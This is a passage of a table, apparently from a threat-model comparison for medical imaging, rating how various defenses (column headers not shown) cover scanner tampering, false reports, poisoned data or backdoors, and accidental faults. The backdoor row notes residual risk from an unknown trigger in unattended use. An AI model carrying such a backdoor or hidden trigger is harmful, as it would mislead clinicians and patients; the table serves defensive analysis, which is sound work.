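| Tampering before the scanner signs | No | No | Seldom | Seldom | Partly | No | Nothing earlier to compare with |
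| False report on a genuine scan | No | No | No | Yes, by a second radiologist | Partly | No | Staff who cooperate |
| Poisoned data or a backdoor | No | Only for changes after signing | Seldom | Yes | No | Partly | An unknown trigger in unattended use |
| Accidental fault | Seldom | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for faults that affect many scans | A clerical error affecting one patient |
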